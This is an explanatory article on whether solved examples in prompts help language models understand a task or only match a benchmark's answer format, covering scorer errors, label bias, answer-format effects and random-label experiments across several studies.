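# Examples in prompts: do they improve a language model's grasp of a task, or only its fit to a benchmark's format?

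## What examples in a prompt are, and why they might help

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before the question given to a language model, a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers do this mostly on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and it often raises scores.

Take an invented benchmark of film reviews, where the model has to say whether the reviewer's verdict is favourable. With no examples (zero-shot), the whole prompt might be:

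```
Review: The plot drags, but the last half hour is superb.
Sentiment:
```

The few-shot version puts solved cases in front:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect cast.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Lovely songs, though it runs far too long.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The plot drags, but the last half hour is superb.
Sentiment:
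```

An example is a question together with its answer. The label space is the set of allowed answers, which here are "positive" and "negative". Suppose also that the people who labelled this benchmark marked a review as negative if it contained any complaint. The label on the review with the lovely songs follows that rule. The rule also makes "negative" the right answer for the review with the dragging plot, though most readers would have said "positive".

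For arithmetic, an example can show how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself:

```
Question: A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls.
How many rolls are left?
Answer: Three trays of 12 rolls make 36 rolls. 36 - 20 = 16.
The answer is 16.
```

In a worked solution, the steps before the final answer are a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this term in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* for intermediate reasoning steps written in ordinary language. Their opening illustration asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when the example in its prompt gives only an answer, but when the same example includes its steps, the model writes out steps of its own and reaches the correct answer, 9.

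### GPT-3 and the first few-shot scores

Few-shot prompting became a standard method with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Until then, getting a language model to do a particular task well usually meant fine-tuning it, that is, changing its weights by further training on thousands of labelled cases. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the weights alone and put the task into the prompt, as an instruction, some examples, or both. Doing a task from what the prompt contains, with no change to the weights, is what they called in-context learning. These are some of GPT-3's scores, in per cent correct:

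| Task | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (also factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Remove symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples in what they called "few-shot" prompts, as many as the model's input could hold. For the word puzzles they used 100, which would now count as many-shot prompting (dozens to thousands of examples).

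The gains in the table can hardly all have the same cause. On WebQuestions the score nearly triples, yet the examples are other questions with other answers. The facts behind the extra correct answers must almost all have been in the weights already, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the style of the questions or of the expected answers was unfamiliar to the model. LAMBADA has a different difficulty. The answer is always a single word that ends the sentence, but a model that simply continues text has no way of telling that, and it spreads its probability over continuations that run on. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank layout settle the matter. (The zero-shot prompt had another layout, so the ten-point gain measures the examples and the layout together. The same switch cost the smallest model in the family almost 20 points.)

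Removing the inserted symbols is the task in the table most likely to have been new to GPT-3. The model could rarely do it without examples, and strings like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" are unlikely to turn up in ordinary text. Brown and colleagues conclude that the model does appear to learn the task from the prompt, though they cannot confirm that the task was absent from the training data. A hundred examples make the rule for reversed words plain, but GPT-3 still failed, possibly because it processes text in chunks of several letters and has poor access to the letters themselves. A score that stays flat as examples are added can therefore mean that the model could not carry out the rule, even if the examples had conveyed it.

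### Kinds of model, scorers and fixed numbers of examples

GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text. When such a model is given a question alone, a list of further questions is as plausible a continuation as an answer. Examples give it a pattern to continue. Instruction-tuned models are also trained to follow instructions, and reasoning models to work at length before they answer. Both kinds can answer a question without examples.

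A benchmark also needs a scorer, the program that extracts an answer from the model's output and marks it. Some scorers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers and count the most probable as its choice. Others let the model write freely, then search the text for a letter, a number or a set phrase. These decisions can affect a model's score as much as the examples do. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating models, collects several models' published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2 per cent in an evaluation that ranked the full text of each option, and 78.6 per cent in one that listed lettered options and ranked the letters. Both evaluations used 25 examples.

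Because examples change scores, a fair comparison between models needs the same number of examples for each, and preferably the same ones. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, came with a fixed prompt of five examples, and Gu and colleagues credit that prompt with making its results more reproducible than most. Tests on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems, usually use eight. Wei and colleagues also used eight worked solutions for nearly all their arithmetic benchmarks. They wrote these by hand because most of their datasets had no training questions to borrow. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score on ARC-Challenge with 25 examples, and Hugging Face's public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, also used 25.

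There may be no deep reason for using 25 examples. Gu and colleagues complain that public leaderboards do not always document the reasons for such choices, and that other reports ran ARC-Challenge with no examples. Their own standard uses five, chosen by hand so that the answers cover the possible labels evenly. They say that more examples require more computation and generally make no meaningful difference to scores.

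Some evaluations still use the old numbers of examples. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, tested small base models with 25 examples on ARC-Challenge and eight on GSM8K, and called these standard protocols. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also uses 25 on ARC-Challenge, following the leaderboard. Tests of models trained further after the base stage have mostly stopped including examples. In *Lecture 12* of his course on such training, Nathan Lambert recalls a mixture of zero-shot and few-shot tests in summer 2024 and says that everyone had switched to zero-shot by early 2025.

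People who still compare prompts with and without examples on recent models get mixed results. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports ARC-Challenge scores on 500 questions, zero-shot and with worked solutions in the prompt. Qwen3-8B rose from 40.4 to 50.8 per cent. Gemma-4-E4B slipped from 90.6 to 88.4, a difference small enough to be chance. Phi-4-Reasoning went from 27.4 to 24.6, both about what guessing among four options would give. A model trained to reason should do better than that on school science, so the scorer probably could not find its answers. If so, some of Qwen3-8B's gain may also come from the scorer finding more of its answers, rather than from the model getting more questions right.

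### Where a gain can come from

Suppose that adding the three examples to the film-review prompt raises a model's score from 60 to 80 per cent.

Perhaps the examples only made the model's answers easier to mark. Without examples, the model wrote that the reviewer had been bored and wanted the time back. A scorer that searches for "positive" or "negative" found neither word and marked the answer wrong. With examples, the model wrote "negative" and the scorer marked it correct, though the model's judgement of the review was the same.

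The model may also not have known which answers were permitted. "Mixed" and three stars out of five are both sensible verdicts on a film with a slow plot and a superb ending, but neither earns a mark. This differs a little from the marking problem, because even a patient human marker could not turn "mixed" into "negative". The examples change the model's answer by showing that there are only two labels. Still, it seems reasonable to group both cases under format matching, a gain that comes from giving answers in the form the benchmark expects.

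The examples may also have indicated what the task was. A base model that receives one review and the word "Sentiment" might continue with a second review, or with a paragraph about the director. After three solved examples, it classifies the review. Its training data contained many reviews with verdicts attached, so it already had the ability to classify them, and the examples only brought that ability into use. This effect, called task recognition, would raise the score on every plain review in the benchmark, but the model would still label the review about the dragging plot "positive".

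To label that review correctly for the right reason, the model has to learn the house rule from the prompt. This is task learning, which means extracting from the examples a rule that the model did not already apply. One example is weak evidence for a rule. The review with the lovely songs would fit equally well with a rule that the last clause decides the label, and under that rule the review with the dragging plot would be positive. To see task learning here, a benchmark's author would need several more mixed reviews in the prompt, some of them ending on praise.

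All of this can happen at once, and a single pair of scores cannot separate the contributions, so researchers have to vary parts of the examples separately. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) distinguish four things that examples supply: the pairing of each input with its correct label, the kind of text used as input, the set of possible labels, and the layout of inputs followed by labels. They varied these separately and found, among other things, that choosing the labels at random reduced performance surprisingly little.

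### Recognising a task, and understanding one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, give task recognition a precise form. Write the examples as inputs x₁, …, x_K with labels y₁, …, y_K, and the new question as x. A model that uses the examples for recognition alone satisfies

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

On the left, the probability of an answer y depends on the examples as pairs. On the right, it depends only on the collection of inputs and the collection of labels, not on which label went with which input, so shuffling the labels among the three film reviews would not change the model's predictions. Under task learning, shuffling would change them, because the model learns the rule from how inputs and labels are paired.

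Recognition is hard to classify as either a better grasp of the task or a better fit to the benchmark's format. It changes more than formatting, because the model that used to write about the director now reads each review and judges it, and no repair to the scorer would have produced those judgements from the old output. But the examples worked more like a missing instruction than a new rule. Brown and colleagues point out that people need this sort of help too. For example, a request to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash leaves open what the table should contain. They call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some such cases. A gain from recognition may therefore mean that the model could already do the task and the zero-shot score was too low.

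Recognizing a task and learning one are not sharply distinct. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from recognizing a task already in the training data, through handling it in a new format or adapting to a particular style of question, to learning a skill from scratch. They expect GPT-3's place on it to vary with the task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but it could plausibly learn to unscramble words from the prompt. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that even when a model learns a mapping to arbitrary new labels, it might be matching the pattern to some concept from its training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. Their test shows whether the pairing of inputs and labels matters, but not how the model uses it.

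So "understanding" needs a definition that lets a score count as evidence for or against it. A workable definition is that performance depends on the rule the examples illustrate and persists when surface features change. For the film reviews, suppose the labellers had let any praise make a review positive, and the examples showed this. If performance depends on the rule, the answer for the dragging plot should switch to "positive". If performance persists, the model should still apply the complaint rule to a restaurant review, a three-page review, or a review laid out in a different template. Tests of persistence use questions that differ systematically from the examples. A model that copies the most frequent label fails on dependence. A model that relies on the word "though" will seem to understand the task until it is given complaints without that word.

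This definition covers only the model's behaviour, not what goes on inside it, and it applies to a model together with its prompt. To find out whether the examples improved the model's understanding, we have to compare it with the same model given the same task in clear words and no examples. A model that passes with the instruction alone already understands the task in this sense, and if adding examples doesn't raise its score, that isn't evidence that it lacks understanding.

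## Check the scoring before comparing anything

On the invented film-review benchmark, three examples raised the score from 60 to 80 per cent. The scorer may have treated the two sets of answers differently. This is the easiest explanation to test, and the one to test first, because a scoring error carries over into every later comparison.

### Two ways of marking an answer

A scorer that searches the model's output for a label can miss a correct zero-shot answer that doesn't contain one, as in the film-review case. It can also pick up the wrong label, such as "negative" from "by no means a negative review". When the prompt includes examples with one-word answers, the model tends to answer in one word too, which avoids both problems.

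A limit on output length can distort scores in a similar way. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K with limits of 192 and 768 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 19.5 per cent under the short limit, which cut it off before it had finished, and 78.0 under the long one. Fine-tuned versions answered in about 20 characters and scored the same under both limits. Fine-tuning the larger Qwen3.5-9B seemed to raise its score from 1.0 to 14.0 under the short limit, but lowered it from 24.0 to 14.5 under the long one. The paper studied fine-tuning rather than examples in prompts, but examples with short answers could create the same illusion by getting a model to answer before the limit cuts it off. Cheng and colleagues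 found a different fault in GSM8K scoring, an error in answer extraction.

Other scorers never look at free text. They take each permitted answer a, made up of tokens a₁ to aₙ, and compute how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the prompt:

score(a) = (1/n) · Σₜ log p(aₜ | prompt, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n, the number of tokens in the answer, stops long answers from losing merely because they are long.

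A scorer of this kind always returns an answer, so its mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose a model is given a warm review and assigns most of its probability to "glowing" and "favourable". It assigns 1 per cent to "positive" and 2 per cent to "negative", perhaps because "negative" was more common in its training text. The scorer then records "negative", even though the model interpreted the review correctly.

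### Repairing the comparison

The first step is to read the outputs that the scorer marked wrong in both the zero-shot and few-shot runs, preferably without knowing which prompt produced which. It also helps to read some of the answers marked right, since a loose rule will match "positive" inside "not positive". The next step is to count, for each prompt, the outputs from which the scorer extracted nothing.

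Suppose the film benchmark has 200 reviews. The scorer marked 120 zero-shot answers correct and found no label in another 40, but a human reader would accept 30 of those. The correct zero-shot score is then 75 per cent, and if the few-shot outputs had no such failures, the gain from the examples shrinks from 20 points to 5. Correcting the comparison means repairing the scoring rule and marking the stored outputs from both prompts again. The model has to run again only if a length limit truncated its answers.

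The next check is to add a sentence such as "Answer with one word, positive or negative" to both prompts and run them again. The zero-shot prompt then includes the allowed labels, which previously only the examples had shown. If this closes the gap between the scores, the model did not need solved examples to get the higher score. The gain may still have involved more than format matching, because asking the model to call a review positive or negative also more or less names the task, which helps the model recognize it.

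With a probability scorer, the thing to check is how often each option scores highest, because there are no unparsed outputs to count. If half the reviews are favourable and the model picks "negative" for 90 per cent of all the reviews, it probably leans towards that word whatever the review says.

### Five models sorting news articles

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (July 2026), Dwivedi and Soni applied part of this procedure to AG News, a benchmark in which the model sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. They gave five instruction-tuned models 200 articles each, with up to eight examples in the prompt. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, listed the four categories and asked for only the category name. The score is F1, which combines precision, the share of articles the model put in a category that belong there, with recall, the share of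 articles belonging in a category that the model put there. F1 is averaged over the four categories, and perfect sorting scores 1.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
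| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (repaired scorer) | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

A single labelled article can't have taught Llama 3.1 8B to tell sport from business, so the jump from 0.525 to 0.865 must come mostly from an ability it already had. Dwivedi and Soni think the model needed to see the output format. That is plausible, but they don't report how many of this model's outputs couldn't be parsed, so its zero-shot answers may have been impossible to score or may have named the wrong category. The cause of the collapse at eight examples is just as uncertain. They attribute it to the length of the prompt, but eight news items fill only a small part of the input this model can take.

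For Llama 3.3 70B, they report that their first scorer found no label in 19.5 per cent of the zero-shot outputs and 76 per cent of the five-example outputs. Here the scoring error exaggerated the harm from adding examples. Five examples appeared to cut F1 from 0.796 to 0.256 under the first scorer, but only from 0.907 to 0.785 under the repaired one.

The repaired scorer still shows a drop to 0.635 with two examples, and it found a label in each of those outputs. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the examples disturbed a model that had been classifying well, by prompting it to deliberate at greater length. But their scorer uses the first category name in the output, so if the model writes that a story about world markets belongs under Business, the scorer records World. Longer answers would produce more such errors, so part of the drop may still be a scoring problem.

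The printed code also does not explain the original failure counts. The typical failure Dwivedi and Soni quote is a sentence ending in "World", a word the first scorer, as printed in the paper, would have matched. The sentence is also too long for the 20-token limit they report. The only outputs that the second printed scorer can parse and the first cannot are those that spell Science/Technology differently, and only about a quarter of the articles belong in that category. Finding out how much of the drop is real would require the raw outputs.

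Even with perfect scoring, the results come from one dataset and one fixed set of examples, always ordered by category. With three examples or fewer, at least one of the four categories has no example. The gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini are small enough that, with 200 articles, they could be due to chance.

### Letters or the text of the answer

Changing the answer format can make a gain from examples appear or disappear, even when the scorer works exactly as intended. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared two kinds of probability scoring on 22 models. In one, the prompt lists lettered options and the scorer compares the letters. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the scorer compares the full text of each answer. These are their results for Qwen3-8B-Base, in per cent correct, with the few-shot scores averaged over five random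 draws of examples:

| Benchmark and format | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, letters | 85.9 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| CommonsenseQA, answer text | 31.1 | 70.8 | 73.8 |
| HellaSwag, letters | 29.2 | 84.5 | 85.5 |
| HellaSwag, answer text | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday objects and situations, ten examples add more than 40 points when the model is scored by answer text, but nothing when it is scored by letter. The zero-shot score with letters shows that the model could already answer most of these questions. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, the pattern is reversed. The zero-shot score with letters is close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give. The prompt in that format ends with the word "Completion:", which the text of an ending could follow at least as naturally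 as a letter, and a single example is enough to show that a letter is expected.

Examples generally helped much more under the format that suited the task less, but they did not always close the gap. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, examples raised the same model's score by answer text only from 43.8 to 51.5 per cent, while it scored 85.0 per cent with letters and no examples. One question there reads, "Poison causes harm to which of the following?" The model cannot learn from examples of other questions what "the following" refers to.

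Whether examples help or hurt can depend on the scoring format. After seeing ten examples, the small base model Llama-3.2-1B fell from 67.4 to 37.9 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when it had to choose letters. It rose from 55.0 to 70.0 per cent when it was scored by answer text.

Format also affects scores on written answers. Gan and colleagues also asked an untuned model for the same answers in four forms: a plain answer, a bare span of text, a field in JSON (a notation for structured data) and a tagged span. The instruction and correct answers stayed the same, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by up to 70 points between forms. The average swing over six tasks was 22.5 points. Reported gains from examples are often smaller than that, so it is worth testing the prompts with and without examples in a second format before explaining a gain found in the first.

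### Label bias and the order of examples

Researchers noticed this fragility soon after GPT-3 appeared. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled sentences from film reviews and tried them in every order. For one set of examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent depending on the order alone. In a prompt with two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5 to 51.3 per cent.

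They traced the swings to a few biases in the model. It favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt, and favoured those near the end even more. After three positive examples followed by one negative, it called nearly 90 per cent of the test reviews negative. With a single example it often just repeated that example's label, which explains why one example can be worse than none. It also favoured words that were common in its training data. When sorting text into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

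Zhao and colleagues measured these biases by replacing the test question with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between "positive" and "negative", but with one pair of examples GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8 per cent. Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability it received for the meaningless input. If a review gets 55 per cent for "positive" and 45 for "negative", the corrected values are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the predicted label changes to "negative".

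The correction needs no labelled examples, so it can also repair a zero-shot score. For the full-size GPT-3, these are the accuracies with no examples and with eight:

| Task | Uncorrected, 0 to 8 examples | Corrected, 0 to 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 43.9 to 79.1 | 73.9 to 84.3 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 22.0 to 82.3 | 59.7 to 86.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 71.6 to 95.6 | 75.8 to 95.3 |
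| TREC (6 types of question) | 47.4 to 45.6 | 57.4 to 66.9 |

The correction reduces the apparent gain on AG News from 35 points to 10, so most of that gain came from the examples reducing label bias. On the film reviews, most of the gain remains. On TREC, eight examples seem useless in the uncorrected scores, but the corrected scores show a gain of almost 10 points.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) later showed that the order of examples could change accuracy by up to 30 per cent in some models, according to Dwivedi and Soni, who therefore kept their own examples in a fixed order. But a fixed order only keeps the bias constant. Their eight examples are sorted by category and end with two from the same one, so a model with GPT-3's biases would favour that category. Averaging results over several random selections and orders would be safer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024), cited by Gan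 and colleagues, found that switching between equivalent prompt formats could also change few-shot accuracy, by as much as 76 points.

### Training on the test task

A model can also learn a benchmark's format during training. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training, such as mixing question-and-answer templates into the data. They do not regard this as cheating, and it differs from leaking the test questions themselves.

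Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' lead vanished. Fine-tuning only the older models gave them a similar lead over their untuned versions.

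A further experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage comes from familiarity with the format rather than memorised answers. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they had no apparent advantage when scored by answer text, but one appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a related result from a single training run, in which the model became competent at completing factual sentences by step 70,000 but at multiple-choice questions about facts only by step 99,000.

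All of these comparisons between older and newer models used prompts with examples, five each for MMLU and GSM8K. Many older models scored no better than guessing on MMLU until they were fine-tuned, so a few examples did not substitute for that training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not measure zero-shot scores, so what follows about the value of examples is an inference. A model trained on a hundred thousand questions with lettered answers has little left to learn about the format from five more. Its zero-shot score should therefore be higher and its gain from examples smaller, even if it is just as good as an older model at learning a new rule from a prompt. This may partly explain why evaluators of instruction-tuned models could drop examples by early 2025. A shrinking gain on a familiar benchmark is therefore poor evidence that newer models learn less from examples.

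## Replace the correct labels with random ones

Once the scoring is sound, an easy way to find out what the examples contributed is to randomize their labels. In the film-review prompt, this means keeping the reviews, their order and the layout, but choosing each label at random from "positive" and "negative". The review of the warm, funny film may now be labeled "negative". The prompt still shows what kind of text to expect, which answers are allowed and where they go, but on average it gives no information about which reviews deserve which label.

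The test needs three scores: with no examples, with randomly labelled examples and with correctly labelled ones. The share of the gain that survives is

share retained = (random − zero-shot) / (correct − zero-shot)

Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on the film benchmark zero-shot, 78 with randomly labelled examples and 80 with correctly labelled ones. The random labels keep 18 of the 20 points gained from correctly labelled examples, or 90 per cent. But if repairing the scorer lifts the zero-shot score to 75, as in the previous section, they keep only 3 of 5 points, or 60 per cent. A scoring fault that affects only the zero-shot run therefore makes correct labels look less important than they are.

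The score with random labels should be an average over several draws, because a single draw can be misleading. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones will be correct, and a prompt with three examples will have all three correct one time in eight.

### Sixteen examples with labels drawn by chance

Min and colleagues ran this test on six models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3. They scored each model in two ways, which makes 12 combinations, and used 26 datasets: 16 classification tasks and 10 multiple-choice tests. Each prompt held 16 examples, and most results average five random selections of examples. (For GPT-3 and the next largest model they had resources for only six datasets and three selections.)

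Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every combination. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Making every label wrong did not always lower scores much further. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on prompts full of examples, kept 92 per cent of its gain from examples on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 per cent on classification but still did better than with no examples.

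The two ways of scoring were direct and channel. Direct scoring is the probability scoring described in the previous section. Channel scoring puts each label first and compares how probable the review is after it:

- direct: choose the label y with the highest P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x₁₆, y₁₆, x)
- channel: choose the label y with the highest P(x | y₁, x₁, …, y₁₆, x₁₆, y)

If the review about the dragging plot is more probable after "negative" than after "positive", the channel answer is "negative". By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) · P(y), so the direct and channel methods would agree if the model's probabilities were fully consistent with each other and it had no prior bias towards either label. Real models meet neither condition. Channel scoring doesn't require the model to produce a label, so its bias towards particular label words matters less.

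Min and colleagues tried to find out what the examples were contributing, if not correct answers, by varying other parts of them. They used MetaICL and GPT-J on nine of the datasets. The film-review versions below are invented.

| Examples in the prompt | Film-review version | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text, random labels | A sentence about lithographs, labelled "negative" | Usually 3 to 16 points below real inputs with random labels |
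| Real inputs, random English words as labels | "A warm, funny film", labelled "wave" | Direct scoring: 5 to 16 points below random labels from the label space. Channel scoring: 0 to 2 points below, sometimes above |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | A list of reviews, or a list of verdicts | Close to having no examples, or worse |

Direct and channel scoring probably differ in the second row because direct scoring requires the model to produce "positive" or "negative", so the prompt has to show those options, while in channel scoring the model only reads the label. The last row suggests that alternating inputs and labels is itself important, since inputs alone and labels alone each achieved little.

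MetaICL under direct scoring was the exception to the first row, keeping 95 per cent of its classification gain when the examples were unrelated sentences with random labels. Min and colleagues suspect the extra training taught it to rely on the simplest features of a prompt and ignore the rest. Its gain looks very much like format matching. GPT-J, however, lost a good deal when the inputs were unrelated, although the labels and layout stayed the same.

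The small average drops are also hard to interpret on their own, because a 5-point loss erases a quarter of a 20-point gain but all of a 5-point gain. Min and colleagues also note that several models with direct scoring did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels. In those cases, random labels could not lower accuracy much.

### Where correct labels matter more

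Yoo, Kim and colleagues replied within months, in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022). They objected that averages over many datasets hid large differences, and measured the part of the gain that random labels destroy:

(correct − random) / (correct − zero-shot)

This is 1 minus the share retained, clipped to between 0 and 1. They tested GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a base model with 20 billion weights, on 17 classification datasets with direct scoring and 16 examples. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every percentage point of labels they made wrong, so going from all correct to all wrong would lower it by about 30 points.

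The shares in this table follow from the scores that Yoo and colleagues print for individual datasets:

| Dataset, model and measure | No examples | Random labels | Correct labels | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews), GPT-NeoX, accuracy | 74.5 | 84.9 | 88.3 | 76% |
| SST-2, GPT-J, accuracy | 75.5 | 53.6 | 90.3 | −148% |
| TREC (types of question), GPT-NeoX, accuracy | 21.2 | 42.6 | 67.4 | 46% |
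| Ethos-race (hate speech), GPT-J, accuracy | 32.2 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 50% |
| Ethos-race, GPT-J, F1 | 31.9 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 97% |

With random labels, one model kept three quarters of its gain on the film reviews, while the other scored far below its zero-shot result on the same reviews. In the hate-speech rows, which share the same model and comments, half the gain remains by one measure and nearly all of it by the other. Min and colleagues used F1 for classification, while Yoo and colleagues mainly used accuracy.

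On the hate-speech dataset, GPT-J given correctly labelled examples had an accuracy of 78.16 per cent in all five runs and an F1 of 43.87, exactly what a model would score by giving every comment the more common label. The examples had apparently taught it which label was more common but nothing about hate speech. Choosing labels at random with equal probability removed that information, and accuracy fell. When Yoo and colleagues instead shuffled the correct labels among the examples, which kept the label frequencies the same, accuracy stayed at 78.16 per cent. Some of the apparent benefit of correct labels therefore came from showing how common each label was. Shuffling is the better control on an imbalanced dataset, although it leaves more labels correct by chance.

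When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in the examples on five imbalanced datasets, accuracy still depended on whether the labels were correct, so label frequency doesn't explain the whole effect. They also found that this dependence weakened with channel scoring, with Zhao and colleagues' correction for label bias, and with longer task descriptions in the prompt, and that it grew with the number of examples.

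Accuracy can also hide a change in the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 95 per cent for the warm, funny film when its examples have correct labels, and 57 per cent when the labels are random. It answers "positive" both times, so its accuracy doesn't change. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the average log probability of the correct label. For the base model Llama 2 70B on SST-2, random labels lowered it by 0.51, which amounts to multiplying the probability of the correct label by about 0.6, as in the invented figures above.

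Kossen and colleagues tested seven models on nine datasets, with as many examples as would fit. Wherever correctly labelled examples beat guessing, random labels almost always did significantly worse, and Llama 2 70B did worse with random labels on all nine datasets. The harm grew with the number of examples and the size of the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw so little harm for four reasons: they did not look at probabilities, they stopped at 16 examples, only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights, and some of their scores were close to guessing.

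### Following each answer from one prompt to the other

Instead of changing the labels, a researcher can look at what the examples did to each answer. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, sorted the outputs of four instruction-tuned models into three groups. Some gave an answer outside the label space, such as "neutral" where only positive and negative count. Others chose a permitted answer but worded it in a way the scorer did not recognise. The rest were permitted and recognisable. Comparing each answer with and without examples gives three parts of the gain, where N is the number of questions:

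- label space = (answers brought into the label space and marked right − right answers lost from it) / N
- format = (answers put into recognisable wording and marked right − right answers lost to unrecognisable wording) / N
- discrimination = (wrong answers turned right − right answers turned wrong) / N, counting only questions with recognisable answers both times

Suppose that adding examples to the prompt raises accuracy on the film benchmark's 200 reviews by 20 points. For 30 reviews, the examples only put an already correct verdict into wording the scorer recognises, so format contributes 15 points. For another ten, they change a verdict of "mixed" to a permitted label, which is right six times, so label space contributes 3 points. Among the remaining 160 reviews, 12 wrong answers become right and 8 right ones become wrong, so discrimination contributes 2 points.

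With five correctly labelled examples, label space and format helped every model on all nine classification datasets and accounted for a large part of the gain. The gain from discrimination was small and unstable. The examples corrected many wrong answers but made a similar number of correct answers wrong, and on every dataset discrimination got worse overall for at least one model.

When Long and colleagues replaced every example label with a wrong one, discrimination fell sharply, but the proportion of answers that moved into a permitted, recognisable form hardly changed. This would explain why wrong labels could lower a total score so little, since discrimination was the smallest part of it. An instruction listing the permitted labels did about as much as the examples for every model except Llama 2, and examples added very little once that instruction was in the prompt.

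The label-space part may include more than formatting, though. If examples change a model's answer from "mixed" to "negative", the model may have guessed between two options, which would be right half the time by luck. Or it may have read the review more carefully because the examples made the task clear, which is task recognition. The split puts both in the label-space part. It is also not very informative about base models, which often don't attempt the task at all without examples.

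### Random labels on a newer base model

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported this test on Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion weights. They used it as a baseline for internal coherence maximization, which trains a model on its own labels. On three datasets, prompting with two randomly labelled examples closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with correct labels.

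The share varied with the task. On Alpaca, where the model judges which of two replies to a request is better, one example with a random label came within a point of what correct labels achieved. On GSM8K the model did not solve the arithmetic problems, but judged whether a proposed solution was true or false. Four random examples reached about 61 per cent, roughly 10 points above zero-shot, and 16 correct ones about 68. That puts the zero-shot score near 51, and

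(61 − 51) / (68 − 51) = 10/17 ≈ 59 per cent

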